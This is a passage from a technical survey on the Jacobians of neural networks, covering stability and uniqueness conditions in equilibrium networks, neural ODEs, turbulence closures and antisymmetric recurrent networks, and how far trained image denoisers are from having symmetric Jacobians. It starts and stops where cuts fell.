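Even if the theorem applies, the slope at one state can't replace m. *Well-posedness of neural turbulence closures and tangent dissipation* (Zhang and Karniadakis, 2026) gives an example that amounts to F(x) = x + x³, where F(x) = 0 has the solution x = 0. The slope is 1 + 3x², which is never less than 1, so m = 1. At x = 1, F is 2 and the slope is 4. Dividing F by this slope suggests that the solution is 0.5 away, but it is 1 away. Dividing F by m gives 2, which is a correct upper bound on the distance.

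The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if F(x) = Jx and J has rows (1, −10) and (0, 1), then S has an eigenvalue of −4, but F(x) = r still has exactly one solution for every r.

### Monotone equilibrium networks

The simplest way to satisfy a condition at every state is to make J the same at every state. A monotone equilibrium network does this. With ReLU activation, its output z solves

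z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b).

The operator from the first section, F(z) = (I − W)z − (Ux + b), has the constant Jacobian I − W, so m is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of I − W. With ReLU, an entry of F(z) must be zero where the corresponding entry of z is positive, but may be positive where that entry of z is zero. The proof still works because the extra term this adds to the dot product is never negative.

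Li and colleagues show that W has a margin of at least m exactly when one can write it as

W = (1 − m)I − PᵀP + Q − Qᵀ

for some square matrices P and Q. Training can then adjust P and Q freely without ever violating the condition.

Rounding the weights to fewer bits, which saves memory, changes W by some matrix ΔW and can lower m by at most the spectral norm ‖ΔW‖. The rounded network therefore still has exactly one solution if ‖ΔW‖ is less than m. Li and colleagues tested this on a network with 100 hidden units, which classified 98.22% of MNIST test digits correctly and had m = 0.227:

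| Bits per weight | ‖ΔW‖/m | Solver iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.36 | No convergence within 2,000 |
| 4 | 2.66 | No convergence within 2,000 |
| 5 | 1.25 | About 1,730 |
| 8 | 0.15 | About 450 |
| No rounding | 0 | 424 |

Rounding the weights to 8 bits didn't reduce accuracy. At 5 bits, ‖ΔW‖ exceeded m, but the margin after rounding was still 0.045, so the solver converged. At 4 bits, the margin fell to −0.142. Training the network with 4-bit weights from the start kept the margin positive, at 0.006, and gave 96.78% accuracy.

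A small margin slows the solver, which repeats z → ReLU(z − αF(z)) with a step size α. Each step multiplies the distance between two states by at most √(1 − 2αm + α²L²), where L is the spectral norm of I − W. This follows from the same calculation as for residual networks, because ReLU can't increase the distance. With L = 1.845 and the best α, the bound is 0.992. The term Q − Qᵀ doesn't affect m, but it can increase L and so weaken this guarantee.

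A positive m is sufficient for a well-behaved network but not necessary, although Li and colleagues call it both. If W has rows (0, 10) and (0, 0), m is −4, but there is always exactly one solution, because the second entry of z depends only on the input, and the first depends only on the second and the input.

They also bound how far rounding moves the solution. At 8 bits, the bound is 18% of the solution's length. They measured displacements for 2,560 test inputs at four precisions from 6 to 16 bits, and all were 3 to 10 times smaller than the bounds.

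The same reasoning connects m to the classification margin. Changing the input by δ changes Ux by Uδ, so z moves by at most ‖U‖‖δ‖/m. If a final layer with weight matrix C maps z to logits, the gap between any two logits changes by at most √2‖C‖‖U‖‖δ‖/m. The distance from the input to the class boundary is therefore at least the original gap divided by √2‖C‖‖U‖/m.

### Logarithmic norms in neural ODEs

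A neural ODE replaces a stack of layers with a learned differential equation. In an image classifier, an ordinary layer maps the image to an initial state, the state evolves under the equation for a time T, and a final layer maps the result to a class. If the logarithmic norm of the equation's Jacobian is at most δ at every state, the distance between any two states after time T is at most e^(δT) times their initial distance.

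In *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) use the equation dx/dt = σ(Wx + b), whose Jacobian is DW, where D is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes. To cover every state, they choose an activation function whose slope is always between 0.1 and 1 and take the largest logarithmic norm of DW over all such D. For the rotation weights from the second section, this maximum is 0.45, which guarantees a stretch of at most 1.57 for T = 1.

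They first train the network normally, then use optimisation to find the smallest change to W that brings the largest logarithmic norm down to a chosen δ. Finally, they fix the new W and retrain the other layers, holding the norms of those layers at set values. This takes about twice as long as ordinary training. They choose a moderate, positive δ because forcing the state to contract can reduce accuracy.

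They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the loss. For comparison, they also trained networks whose Jacobian has the form −WᵀDW. This matrix is symmetric and has no positive eigenvalues, so the motion can never increase distances. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean images and under the strongest attack they report:

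| Data | Change per pixel | Ordinary training | Never expanding | Chosen δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.12 | 97.7% / 6.2% | 90.2% / 43.7% | 97.7% / 46.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.06 | 88.2% / 10.9% | 83.3% / 41.4% | 88.4% / 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 74.6% / 32.1% | 75.2% / 41.0% | 76.2% / 47.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.012 | 91.7% / 28.2% | 90.7% / 47.9% | 92.2% / 53.3% |

The gains under attack are large, but De Marinis and colleagues chose δ separately for each attack strength, so the two figures in a cell of the last column may come from different networks. They tested only single-step attacks, and multi-step attacks usually find more errors. The second round of training also fixed the norms of the other layers, so the logarithmic norm may not account for the whole gain. The bound on distances holds for every input if the numerical solver is accurate.

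### Learned monotone operators

Fixing J or limiting the slopes restricts the network's design. Belkouchi and colleagues instead used an ordinary image network and penalised negative eigenvalues of S during training. They wanted to restore photographs that had been blurred and passed through a saturating sensor. They trained a network F to reproduce the blurring and saturation, then used a solver to search for an image x for which F(x) matched the observed photograph. The solver is guaranteed to converge if F is monotone, meaning that S has no negative eigenvalues anywhere.

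They trained networks for eight combinations of blur, saturation and noise. Without the penalty, the smallest eigenvalue of S over the test images was between −0.30 and −0.17. With the penalty, it was between 0.007 and 0.019, but the average pixel error in imitating the blur was 2 to 5 times as large, though still at most 1.6% of the brightness range. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because a monotone network can't perfectly match the true operation, which isn't monotone.

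The penalised networks were still useful for restoration. When the sensor also reduced the contrast, the restored images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of closeness to the original) 6 to 8 decibels higher than with a learned linear model. Part of this advantage may be because the linear model had no constant term, which it needed to represent the loss of contrast.

The positive eigenvalues don't prove that the networks are monotone. Belkouchi and colleagues measured S at test images, but the solver also passes through partly restored images, and the convergence proof requires S to have no negative eigenvalues there either. As in the example with a slope of 3 at every whole number, S can have only positive eigenvalues at every sampled image and still have a negative one in between. The negative eigenvalues from the unpenalised networks do prove that those networks aren't monotone.

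### Learned models of turbulence

Zhang and Karniadakis provide the most detailed test of what S at one state can predict. Simulating every eddy in a turbulent flow takes a great deal of computation, so engineers often solve only for the average velocity. The averaged equation contains an unknown term for the effect of the eddies, and a formula that estimates this term from the average flow is called a closure. For flow between two parallel walls, the average velocity U at height y satisfies

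1 + νU″ + dτ/dy = 0,

where the 1 represents the pressure driving the flow, ν is the viscosity, and τ is the stress from the eddies. U is zero at both walls. A small neural network supplies τ or dτ/dy.

On a grid of heights, U becomes a vector and the left side becomes a function R(U) with a square Jacobian. Zhang and Karniadakis use the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part as an index. The theorem applies to F = −R if this index is at most −m at every U. The viscous term alone gives an index of −νπ²/4, which guarantees a unique solution as long as the network's contribution to S has no positive eigenvalues at any U. But at the highest Reynolds number they studied, 5,200, ν is 1/5,200, so viscosity alone would still let a disturbance grow about 2,100-fold.

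A common safeguard in closures is to make τ/s nonnegative, where s = U′ is the velocity gradient, but J contains the derivative dτ/ds, which can still be negative. For example, if τ = s/(1 + s²), then τ/s is always positive, but τ falls as s rises above 1, so the closure acts like negative viscosity on small disturbances there.

Zhang and Karniadakis compared five designs. They trained ten networks per design from different random starting weights and tested each network at five Reynolds numbers from 180 to 5,200, for a total of 250 cases. They computed the index at the reference state, which is the average flow from a detailed simulation. Separately, they ran a solver that started from zero flow or from the solution at the next lower Reynolds number, and counted a solution as accurate if its velocity error was below 5%.

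| Design (50 cases each) | Negative index | Solver converged | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0: predicts dτ/dy | 0 | 39 | 0 |
| A1: A0 with a penalty on S | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B0: predicts τ | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| B1: predicts τ so that it never falls as s rises | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| C0: nonnegative τ/s plus a correction | 26 | 13 | 5 |

A1 and B1, the two designs that constrain the derivatives, succeeded in every case. Depending on the Reynolds number, the average error was between 0.02% and 0.50% for B1 and between 0.81% and 1.87% for A1. C0 fitted the training data for dτ/dy at least ten times as closely as A1 at every Reynolds number, but it rarely led to an accurate flow.

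The index separates A1 and B1 from A0 and B0 almost perfectly, but it would have been misleading for C0. It was negative in 26 C0 cases, yet only five C0 cases led to an accurate solution, so at least 21 of the 26 did not. A negative index at the reference state shows only that small disturbances near that state have limited effects. It doesn't ensure that a solution exists nearby or that the solver will reach it from zero flow. A negative index also isn't necessary for an accurate solution, since the one B1 case without a negative index had one.

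The constraints in A1 and B1 also apply away from the reference state. A1's penalty covers the reference flow and the same flow scaled by 0, ¼, ½ and ¾, so it includes the zero flow from which the solver starts. B1 predicts a nonnegative slope and integrates it, which forces τ to rise with s at every state. Constraining these other states probably helps explain why the solver succeeded so reliably.

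Zhang and Karniadakis looked for multiple solutions by running the solver from 10,000 starting flows on one network of each design at a Reynolds number of 1,000. They found seven solutions for A0, 93 for B0 and four for C0. By the theorem, the index can't be negative at every state between two solutions, so these networks violate the condition somewhere, even if the index is negative at the reference state. A1 and B1 each had only one known solution. This is good evidence of uniqueness but not a proof, partly because the solver didn't reach any solution from 44% of A1's starting flows and 60% of B1's.

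Neither A1 nor B1 provably satisfies the theorem's condition. A1's penalty acts only on sampled flows, and B1 doesn't constrain the part of S that depends on how τ changes with U. B1 also computes its integral numerically, so the sign of the slope isn't strictly guaranteed. For flows where the original equation isn't monotone, a closure with no positive eigenvalues in S wouldn't be enough by itself. For example, if the original term is x and the closure is −x, their sum is always zero and every x is a solution.

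The Jacobian at the reference state also overestimated how much errors were amplified. Zhang and Karniadakis estimated the largest possible amplification from its smallest singular value. For the 105 accurate solutions, this estimate was 7 to 1,200 times the actual amplification. The main reason seems to be that the networks' errors rarely pointed in the most sensitive direction.

### Antisymmetric weights and the eigenvalue claim

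Haber and Ruthotto define stability using the eigenvalues of J rather than S. They call a network stable if no eigenvalue of J has a positive real part and the weights change slowly with depth. This definition is one reason for the antisymmetric weights described in the second section.

AntisymmetricRNN applies the idea to sequences. *Discovering long term dependencies in noisy time series data using deep learning* (2020) describes the network's weight matrix as V − Vᵀ − γI, where the small number γ adds damping. In *Anti-Symmetric DGN*, Gravina, Bacciu and Gallicchio (2022) use the same form for networks that pass information between the nodes of a graph.

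For antisymmetric weights W and positive activation slopes D, the eigenvalues of J = DW are purely imaginary, which Haber and Ruthotto's condition allows. This is because DW has the same eigenvalues as D^(1/2)WD^(1/2), which is antisymmetric. (For other weights, the slopes can create eigenvalues with positive real parts, as the counterexample in the second section showed.) But J changes as the state moves, and the eigenvalues of the individual Jacobians don't determine their combined effect over time.

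Two tanh units can be connected with the rotation weights (0, −1) and (1, 0), with no input and no damping. *Generative System Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the state of such a network moves around a closed curve, because log cosh(x₁) + log cosh(x₂) stays constant. The state therefore stays bounded, but two nearby states can still separate. Larger curves take longer to complete, so a state starting at (10.1, 0) falls slightly further behind one starting at (10, 0) on every turn. After about 54 turns, they are on opposite sides of their curves, roughly 20 apart instead of 0.1.

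With a changing input, perturbations can grow exponentially. Suppose the input holds the activation slopes at 1 and 0.42, so J has rows (0, −1) and (0.42, 0). In 2.4 units of time, this J turns the perturbation (0, 1) into (−1.54, 0). If the input then swaps the slopes, J has rows (0, −0.42) and (1, 0), and after another 2.4 units the perturbation is (0, −2.38). If the swaps continue every 2.4 units, the perturbation's length grows by a factor of 1.54 each time, even though the eigenvalues of J are always purely imaginary.

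A little damping doesn't prevent this. With γ = 0.1, all the eigenvalues have a real part of about −0.07, but the perturbation still grows by about 30% between swaps.

Gravina and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that J doesn't change significantly over time, and their stability claim depends heavily on that assumption. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) points out flaws in published stability proofs for recurrent networks, and Ennis (2023), in *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields*, gives counterexamples to earlier stability theorems. The problem was already known in neuroscience. *The simplest problem in the collective dynamics of neural networks* (2008) explains that perturbations to synchronised neurons might grow even if every matrix applied to them has eigenvalues no larger than 1 in magnitude. *Qualitative stability of nonlinear networked systems* (2016) shows that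 two units with time-varying feedback need enough damping to be stable, unless the feedback varies much more slowly or much faster than the units respond.

Two further features of these designs can break even the eigenvalue condition:

- **Gates.** One version of AntisymmetricRNN multiplies each unit's update by a gate between 0 and 1, which uses the same matrix V − Vᵀ − γI. By the product rule, the multiplier of a row of that matrix can then be negative. Take the rotation weights again, with both gates at 0.5 and total inputs of 0 and −3 to the tanh functions. The multipliers are 0.5 and −0.24, and without damping J has a positive eigenvalue of 0.35.
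- **Neighbours.** Gravina and colleagues' proof concerns the Jacobian of one node's update with respect to that node's own state. Suppose two connected nodes each add 0.5 times the other's state before the activation function. Where the slopes are 1, the sum of their states grows at a rate of 0.5, although each node on its own has purely imaginary eigenvalues.

An upper bound on the eigenvalues of S limits how fast any perturbation can grow at any moment. For antisymmetric weights W, the symmetric part of DW is (DW − WD)/2. If all the slopes are between 0 and 1, D differs from I/2 by a diagonal matrix with entries of at most ½ in size, and the I/2 term cancels. The eigenvalues of S are therefore at most ‖W‖/2. Subtracting γx outside the activation function, with γ greater than ‖W‖/2, makes every perturbation shrink, however the input changes. Damping inside the activation function, as in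 AntisymmetricRNN, is less reliable because the slope multiplies the damping too, so a saturated unit is barely damped. In the two-unit network, for any fixed γ, S has a positive eigenvalue when one slope is near 1 and the other is close enough to zero.

This condition is often stricter than necessary, and researchers have looked for weaker ones. *RNNs of RNNs* replaces each weight with its absolute value and shows that if the resulting linear network passes a stability test, the original network is contracting. The test is easy to run, but it ignores the signs of the weights, so antisymmetry doesn't help a network pass it.

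Another approach is to rescale the units so that the symmetric part of the weights minus the decay rates becomes negative. For Hopfield-type networks with constant input, this ensures that the state settles at a single point. *Competition, stability, and functionality in excitatory-inhibitory neural circuits* (2025) extends the result to networks that apply the activation function after summing their inputs, but only if the matrix of decay rates commutes with the weights, as it does when all units decay at the same rate. Without that assumption, the paper offers a conjecture supported by numerical tests.

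### Adding rotation to a contracting model

Antisymmetric terms are safer in a model whose symmetric part already guarantees contraction. For example, if dx/dt = −mx + Ax with A antisymmetric, every perturbation shrinks at exactly the rate m, and A affects only the path it takes. In the equilibrium networks above, Q − Qᵀ is the corresponding antisymmetric term. Without it, I − W would be symmetric and F would be the gradient of a potential.

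Requiring symmetric weights would seriously restrict a model of motion because, as Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues note, a recurrent network with such weights can only descend an energy function. With an antisymmetric term, a contracting model can spiral towards its resting point or follow a rhythmic input, though it still can't sustain a cycle on its own.

Belkouchi and colleagues suggest adding a map with an antisymmetric Jacobian to the gradient of a convex function, which leaves the monotonicity margin unchanged. But if a smooth map's Jacobian is antisymmetric at every x, it must be constant, so the added map can only be Ax + b, with A a fixed antisymmetric matrix. To prove this, let Tᵢⱼₖ be the second derivative of output i with respect to inputs j and k. Swapping the first two indices flips the sign of T, and swapping the last two leaves it unchanged. Alternating these swaps gives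 Tᵢⱼₖ = −Tⱼᵢₖ = −Tⱼₖᵢ = Tₖⱼᵢ = Tₖᵢⱼ = −Tᵢₖⱼ = −Tᵢⱼₖ, so T is zero. Rotation that varies with x also changes S somewhere, so the original gradient needs enough margin to offset the change.

Antisymmetric connections between separate networks can also preserve contraction. Suppose that two recurrent networks have Jacobians J₁ and J₂ and both contract in Euclidean length. If a matrix B carries signals from the second to the first and −Bᵀ carries signals back, the combined Jacobian is

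[[J₁, B], [−Bᵀ, J₂]].

The connections cancel in the symmetric part of the combined Jacobian, leaving only S₁ and S₂, the symmetric parts of the two networks' own Jacobians. The pair therefore contracts at least as fast as the slower network does alone, no matter how strong the connections are. Training can then adjust the connection matrix B freely as long as it doesn't change the two contracting networks. Ennis used this feedback combination to build networks of contracting subnetworks that classified sequences better than earlier provably stable recurrent networks.

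## How far are trained image denoisers from having a symmetric Jacobian?

An image denoiser's Jacobian J is square, so it can be split into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A. In three trained networks, TNRD, DnCNN and DRUNet, A's measured share of J's squared Frobenius norm was between 0.01% and 1%. Denoisers are a good test of training because we know in advance that, for the best possible denoiser, A is zero and S has no negative eigenvalues.

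### The ideal Jacobian is a covariance matrix

Let c be a clean image, and let x be the same image with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² added to every pixel. Many clean images could have produced the same x. The denoiser with the smallest average squared error returns their mean, weighted by how probable each one is given x. If f(x) is this mean, its Jacobian is

J = Cov(c | x)/σ²,

where Cov(c | x) is the covariance matrix of the clean images that could have produced x. The covariance of pixel i with pixel j equals that of j with i, so J is symmetric. For any v of length 1, vᵀCov(c | x)v is the variance of c along v, which can't be negative, so J has no negative eigenvalues.

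To derive the identity, start from Bayes' rule. The probability of c given x is proportional to p(c) exp(−‖x − c‖²/2σ²). As x moves, the logarithm of the exponential factor changes at the rate (c − x)/σ². But the probabilities must still add up to 1, which means that the rates for the log-probabilities themselves must average to zero over the possible clean images. This replaces x with the mean f(x):

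∇ₓ log p(c | x) = (c − f(x))/σ².

Differentiating the weighted mean gives J. Each c contributes c times the gradient of its probability, so J is the average of c(c − f(x))ᵀ/σ², which is the covariance divided by σ². Hen et al. and Graikos et al. derive the identity for diffusion models, where x contains a scaled-down c, which changes only the constant.

For example, suppose that images have two pixels, that the only clean images are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally common, and that σ = 0.5. The ideal denoiser returns tanh(4(x₁ + x₂)) in both pixels. At x = (0, 0), the two clean images are equally likely. Each pixel then has variance 1, and the covariance between them is also 1, so every entry of J is 1/σ² = 4 and the eigenvalues of J are 8 and 0. At x = (1, 1), the clean image is almost certainly (1, 1), and J is practically zero.

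Any antisymmetric part or negative eigenvalue in the Jacobian of a denoiser trained to minimise squared error is therefore an error. A denoiser can have neither and still be poor. For example, one that returns its input unchanged has J = I, which is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, but it removes no noise.

A network can make such errors even if its outputs are nearly perfect, because training penalizes errors in the outputs, not in their derivatives. For example, adding 0.01 sin(100x₂) to the first output of the two-pixel denoiser changes that output by at most 0.01 but changes one off-diagonal entry of J by up to 1.

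### The dispute over regularization by denoising

To restore a blurred or incomplete image, one often looks for the image x that minimises its misfit to the measurements plus a multiple of ρ(x), where ρ, the regulariser, is large for images that look unnatural. In 2017 Romano, Elad and Milanfar proposed building the regulariser from any existing denoiser f:

ρ(x) = ½xᵀ(x − f(x)).

They called this regularization by denoising, or RED. They claimed that the gradient of ρ is x − f(x), which is what the denoiser removes, if the denoiser is locally homogeneous, meaning that making the image brighter by a tiny fraction makes the output brighter by the same fraction. Their algorithms use x − f(x) as the gradient without differentiating the denoiser.

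Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, found a gap in this argument. By the product rule, the gradient is

∇ρ(x) = x − ½f(x) − ½Jᵀx.

Local homogeneity implies Jx = f(x), but the formula contains Jᵀx, so the claimed gradient is correct for a locally homogeneous denoiser only if J is symmetric.

The problem is easiest to see with a linear denoiser, f(x) = Jx, which is exactly homogeneous. The antisymmetric part A of J satisfies xᵀAx = 0, so ρ(x) depends only on the symmetric part S. It equals ½xᵀ(I − S)x, and its gradient is (I − S)x. The algorithm instead uses (I − J)x, which differs from the gradient by −Ax.

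If J isn't symmetric, no choice of regulariser has x − f(x) as its gradient. The Jacobian of x − f(x) is I − J, which is symmetric only if J is, and the Jacobian of a gradient is always symmetric, as the second section explained.

The RED algorithms still restore images well. They look for an image at which the pull of the measurements balances x − f(x), and such an image can exist even if the algorithm isn't minimising anything. Reehorst and Schniter demonstrated this on a noisy picture of a starfish, using a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The algorithm approached a balance point, but the cost it was supposed to minimise did not decrease. This makes it hard to use optimisation methods that choose their step size by checking that the cost has fallen.

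They also measured J for six denoisers on 17 image patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Because each patch has only 256 pixels, they could compute every entry of J by finite differences. The denoisers assumed noise with a standard deviation of 25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The first column below is A's share of the squared Frobenius norm, which is a quarter of the ratio they report. The other two columns give the errors of two formulas for ∇ρ, each as the squared length of the error divided by the squared length of the true gradient. One formula is x − f(x), and the other, x − ½Jx − ½Jᵀx, assumes local homogeneity but not symmetry.

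| Denoiser | Share of A | Error of x − f(x) | Error without assuming symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet thresholding | 0% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Median filter | 38% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Non-local means | 6.3% | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| BM3D | 31% | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| TNRD | 0.9% | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| DnCNN | 0.4% | 1.76 | 1.69 |

Reehorst and Schniter describe every Jacobian except that of wavelet thresholding as far from symmetric. This seems too strong for TNRD and DnCNN, the only trained neural networks among the denoisers, because the norm of A is 7% to 10% of the norm of J. Asymmetry also explains little of their gradient error. For DnCNN, dropping the symmetry assumption lowers the error only from 1.76 to 1.69.

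The rest comes from a failure of local homogeneity. Local homogeneity would make Jx equal f(x), but for DnCNN the two differ by roughly 13% of the length of f(x). Because x and f(x) are nearly equal images, an error of this size can be larger than the difference between x and f(x). The failure does not affect the proof that no regulariser exists, because any asymmetry in the Jacobian is enough for that proof.

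Reehorst and Schniter offer another explanation of why RED works. For the ideal denoiser, x − f(x) is the gradient of −σ² log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of noisy images, even if f is not homogeneous. Moving x in the direction f(x) − x therefore leads towards more probable images. A trained denoiser only approximates this gradient, and A is part of the approximation error.

### Is DRUNet symmetric enough?

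Yuan, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Net2Net*, made the same measurement for DRUNet, a newer denoising network. They used Set12, a collection of 12 standard test images, at noise level 50. The antisymmetric share was 0.01% for DRUNet, compared with 0.29% for DnCNN and 0.65% for TNRD.

Both groups used the same formula and finite-difference step, but different images and noise levels. The shares for DnCNN and TNRD are about a third lower in the 2025 study than in the 2018 one. The share for BM3D fell from 31% to 18%, and the share for non-local means rose from 6% to 19%. Changing the set-up can therefore alter the result threefold, so DRUNet's figure isn't directly comparable with those from 2018. Within the 2025 study, though, DRUNet's share is 29 times smaller than DnCNN's, which probably reflects a real difference between the networks.

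The covariance identity may not explain DRUNet's symmetry. In *PnP-ReG*, for example, Fermanian, Le Pendu and Guillemot (2022) trained their version of DRUNet to minimise absolute error instead of squared error. The best output is then each pixel's median rather than its mean, and the identity doesn't apply to medians.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that DRUNet meets all of RED's conditions and that their restoration method is therefore guaranteed to find the global optimum. The measurements don't support this, because a share of 0.01% is small but not zero, and even an exactly symmetric J wouldn't make ρ convex. If ∇ρ(x) = x − f(x), then ρ is convex only if no eigenvalue of J exceeds 1, and the ideal two-pixel denoiser has an eigenvalue of 8.

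Yuan and colleagues' case for homogeneity also has a gap. DRUNet has no additive constants, so scaling its whole input by a positive number scales its output equally. But that input includes a noise-level map as well as the image, and RED scales only the image. Yuan and colleagues also checked numerically that f((1 + ε)x) is close to (1 + ε)f(x) for a small ε. Reehorst and Schniter had already shown that this check is too easy to pass, because both quantities are close to f(x) when ε is small. DnCNN passed it with a relative squared error of about 0.00000002, but its error in Jx = f(x), the equation the gradient formula needs, was 0.018.

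A more reliable approach is to build the symmetry into the network. Fermanian and colleagues describe earlier denoisers of the form f(x) = x − ∇g(x), where a neural network computes the scalar g(x). J is then the identity minus the matrix of g's second derivatives, so it's exactly symmetric. Fermanian and colleagues instead trained a second network to output the gradient of a regulariser while adjusting the denoiser to match it. This restored images better than keeping the denoiser fixed, which they take as confirmation that ordinary training doesn't produce a denoiser with a matching differentiable regulariser. But their gradient network has an ordinary design, so its own Jacobian isn't guaranteed to be symmetric.

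### Jacobian errors in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps, so its denoiser has to work at every noise level. Hen and colleagues trained and tested a small denoising network of this kind on synthetic 256-dimensional data from a mixture of eight Gaussian distributions. For this mixture, they could calculate the ideal denoiser and its Jacobian exactly.

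The smallest eigenvalue of S was negative on average over 1,024 samples, and J deviated significantly from symmetry. The exact Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so both errors came from the trained network. Hen and colleagues plot the errors against the noise level but don't state their sizes in the text, so they are hard to compare with the percentages for DnCNN and DRUNet.

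Nobody knows the exact Jacobian for photographs, but a negative eigenvalue would still be an error. Hen and colleagues test for negative eigenvalues using the method described in the third section, though their main interest was how a faulty Jacobian affects image restoration.

To restore an image with a diffusion model, one adds a correction at every step that pulls the result towards the measurements. A simple correction, v, comes from comparing the current clean estimate with the measurements. It is zero at missing pixels, because nothing was measured there. Multiplying v by Jᵀ spreads the correction to the missing pixels. With the ideal denoiser, the correction to each missing pixel reflects that pixel's covariance with the observed ones.

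On the synthetic data, Jᵀv generally worked best when Hen and colleagues used the exact denoiser, but it did considerably worse with the trained one. Their method, JAPS, keeps the direction of Jᵀv and rescales it to be as close to v as possible. With the trained denoiser, JAPS gave the most accurate correction of the three.

They also compared JAPS with existing methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. In the table, DDPG doesn't use J, and ΠGDM uses Jᵀ without the rescaling. The first number in each cell is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (higher is better), and the second is LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look (lower is better).

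| Task | DDPG | ΠGDM | JAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold enlargement | 25.6 / 0.302 | 22.9 / 0.268 | 24.6 / 0.195 |
| Gaussian blur | 27.7 / 0.170 | 22.8 / 0.227 | 27.2 / 0.149 |
| Motion blur | 25.9 / 0.210 | 21.0 / 0.292 | 25.3 / 0.184 |
| 90% of pixels missing | 21.9 / 0.395 | 23.7 / 0.231 | 23.7 / 0.168 |
| Large square missing | 21.0 / 0.206 | 19.6 / 0.152 | 19.4 / 0.143 |

Even an imperfect Jacobian seems to be useful. Both methods that use it gave much better-looking results than DDPG on tasks with missing pixels, where the covariances should matter most. JAPS had the best LPIPS in every row, although DDPG was closer to the original pixel by pixel in four of the five tasks. Using J increased the running time from about 4.4 to 8.4 seconds per image because it requires a backward pass at each step.

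JAPS outperforms ΠGDM, but it changes the length of Jᵀv and leaves J's asymmetry and negative eigenvalues in place, so its better results don't show that either fault weakened ΠGDM. The two methods also use different step sizes, though Hen and colleagues found that tuning ΠGDM's step size didn't remove JAPS's overall advantage. Replacing Jᵀv with Sv would test more directly whether asymmetry matters.

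The rescaling factor has the same sign as vᵀJv, so a negative factor would prove that S has a negative eigenvalue. Hen and colleagues report that negative factors are atypical. The corrections therefore rarely point in a direction v where vᵀJv is negative, even if such directions exist.

### Better generators had larger eigenvalues

The covariance identity implies that J should be large where very different clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so an eigenvalue of 8 at (0, 0) in the two-pixel example is correct. A denoiser that returned the same image for every input would have the smallest possible J, zero, which is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, but it would be useless.

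Graikos and colleagues found evidence for this in three models trained on ImageNet: SiT-S, the much larger SiT-XL, and a version of SiT-XL trained with an additional method called REPA. They estimated the ten leading eigenvalues of J for each model, using the block iteration described in the third section. SiT-S, which generates the worst images of the three, had the smallest eigenvalues, and SiT-XL with REPA, which generates the best, had the largest. The differences were clearest during the early and middle steps of generation. The average denoising error didn't separate the models in this way.

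Graikos and colleagues think that SiT-S produces similar images from all inputs near a given noisy image, whereas the better models turn small differences in the noise into different images. Three models are too few to establish a general relationship, and these three also differ in size and training, so the researchers tried changing the eigenvalues directly.

Their method relies on the covariance identity. Let r be the denoiser's error, f(x) − c. For the ideal denoiser, the average of rrᵀ is the covariance of the clean images, which is a multiple of J. The average squared component of r along an eigenvector is therefore proportional to its eigenvalue, so a direction with an eigenvalue of 8 contributes 80 times as much as one with an eigenvalue of 0.1. Training J to respond more strongly along r mainly strengthens its response along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and those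 eigenvectors don't have to be computed. When they instead increased the response to random directions in a two-dimensional test, the model became too sensitive and failed to learn the data.

They also tried the opposite approach, penalising the response to random perturbations as described in the third section. The table shows the results for SiT-S as FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). Guidance is a common technique that pushes each image further towards the requested class.

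| Training | No guidance | Guidance 1.5 | Guidance 4 (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.8 | 30.6 | 13.0 |
| Stronger leading directions | 54.4 | 29.2 | 12.7 |
| Mild penalty on random directions | 56.1 | 27.7 | 12.8 |
| Both | 52.4 | 27.1 | 12.3 |

Raising the leading eigenvalues also improved FID from 41.1 to 36.8 in a larger model, SiT-B, and from 60.8 to 55.1 in a network with a different design. Making the penalty on random directions ten times as strong lowered SiT-S's leading eigenvalues under guidance and worsened its FID without guidance to 63.2. So reducing sensitivity helped only when the penalty was weak enough not to reduce it along the leading directions.

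The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the eigenvalues. Graikos and colleagues compared all the models after the same number of training steps, but the new methods run the denoiser twice per step, so the modified models used more computation. The extra computation can't fully explain the results, since the model with the strong penalty also used it and did worse than the ordinary model.

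Larger eigenvalues weren't enough to produce better images either. Graikos and colleagues usually applied the method only to the 5% of pixels with the largest errors. When they used the whole error, the leading eigenvalues still rose, but the FID only fell from 59.8 to 59.1. The mild penalty improved the FID without noticeably changing the ten leading eigenvalues. Graikos and colleagues also point out that a model that had memorised images for each class could have a huge eigenvalue and still generate poor samples.

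The J of an ideal denoiser can be too large to meet the conditions for stable image restoration. *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (Tan, Mukherjee and Tang, 2025) reviews methods that repeatedly apply a denoiser while fitting the measurements. Several of the convergence proofs require that the denoiser never increase the distance between two images, so the spectral norm of J can't exceed 1. The ideal denoiser for the two-pixel images violates this condition. Forcing a network to satisfy it would make the algorithm more predictable but the denoiser less accurate.

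Graikos and colleagues' eigenvalue estimates also depend on treating J as symmetric, since each one is really the length ‖Jv‖ for a vector v. If v is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ and length 1, then

‖Jv‖² = λ² + ‖Av‖²,

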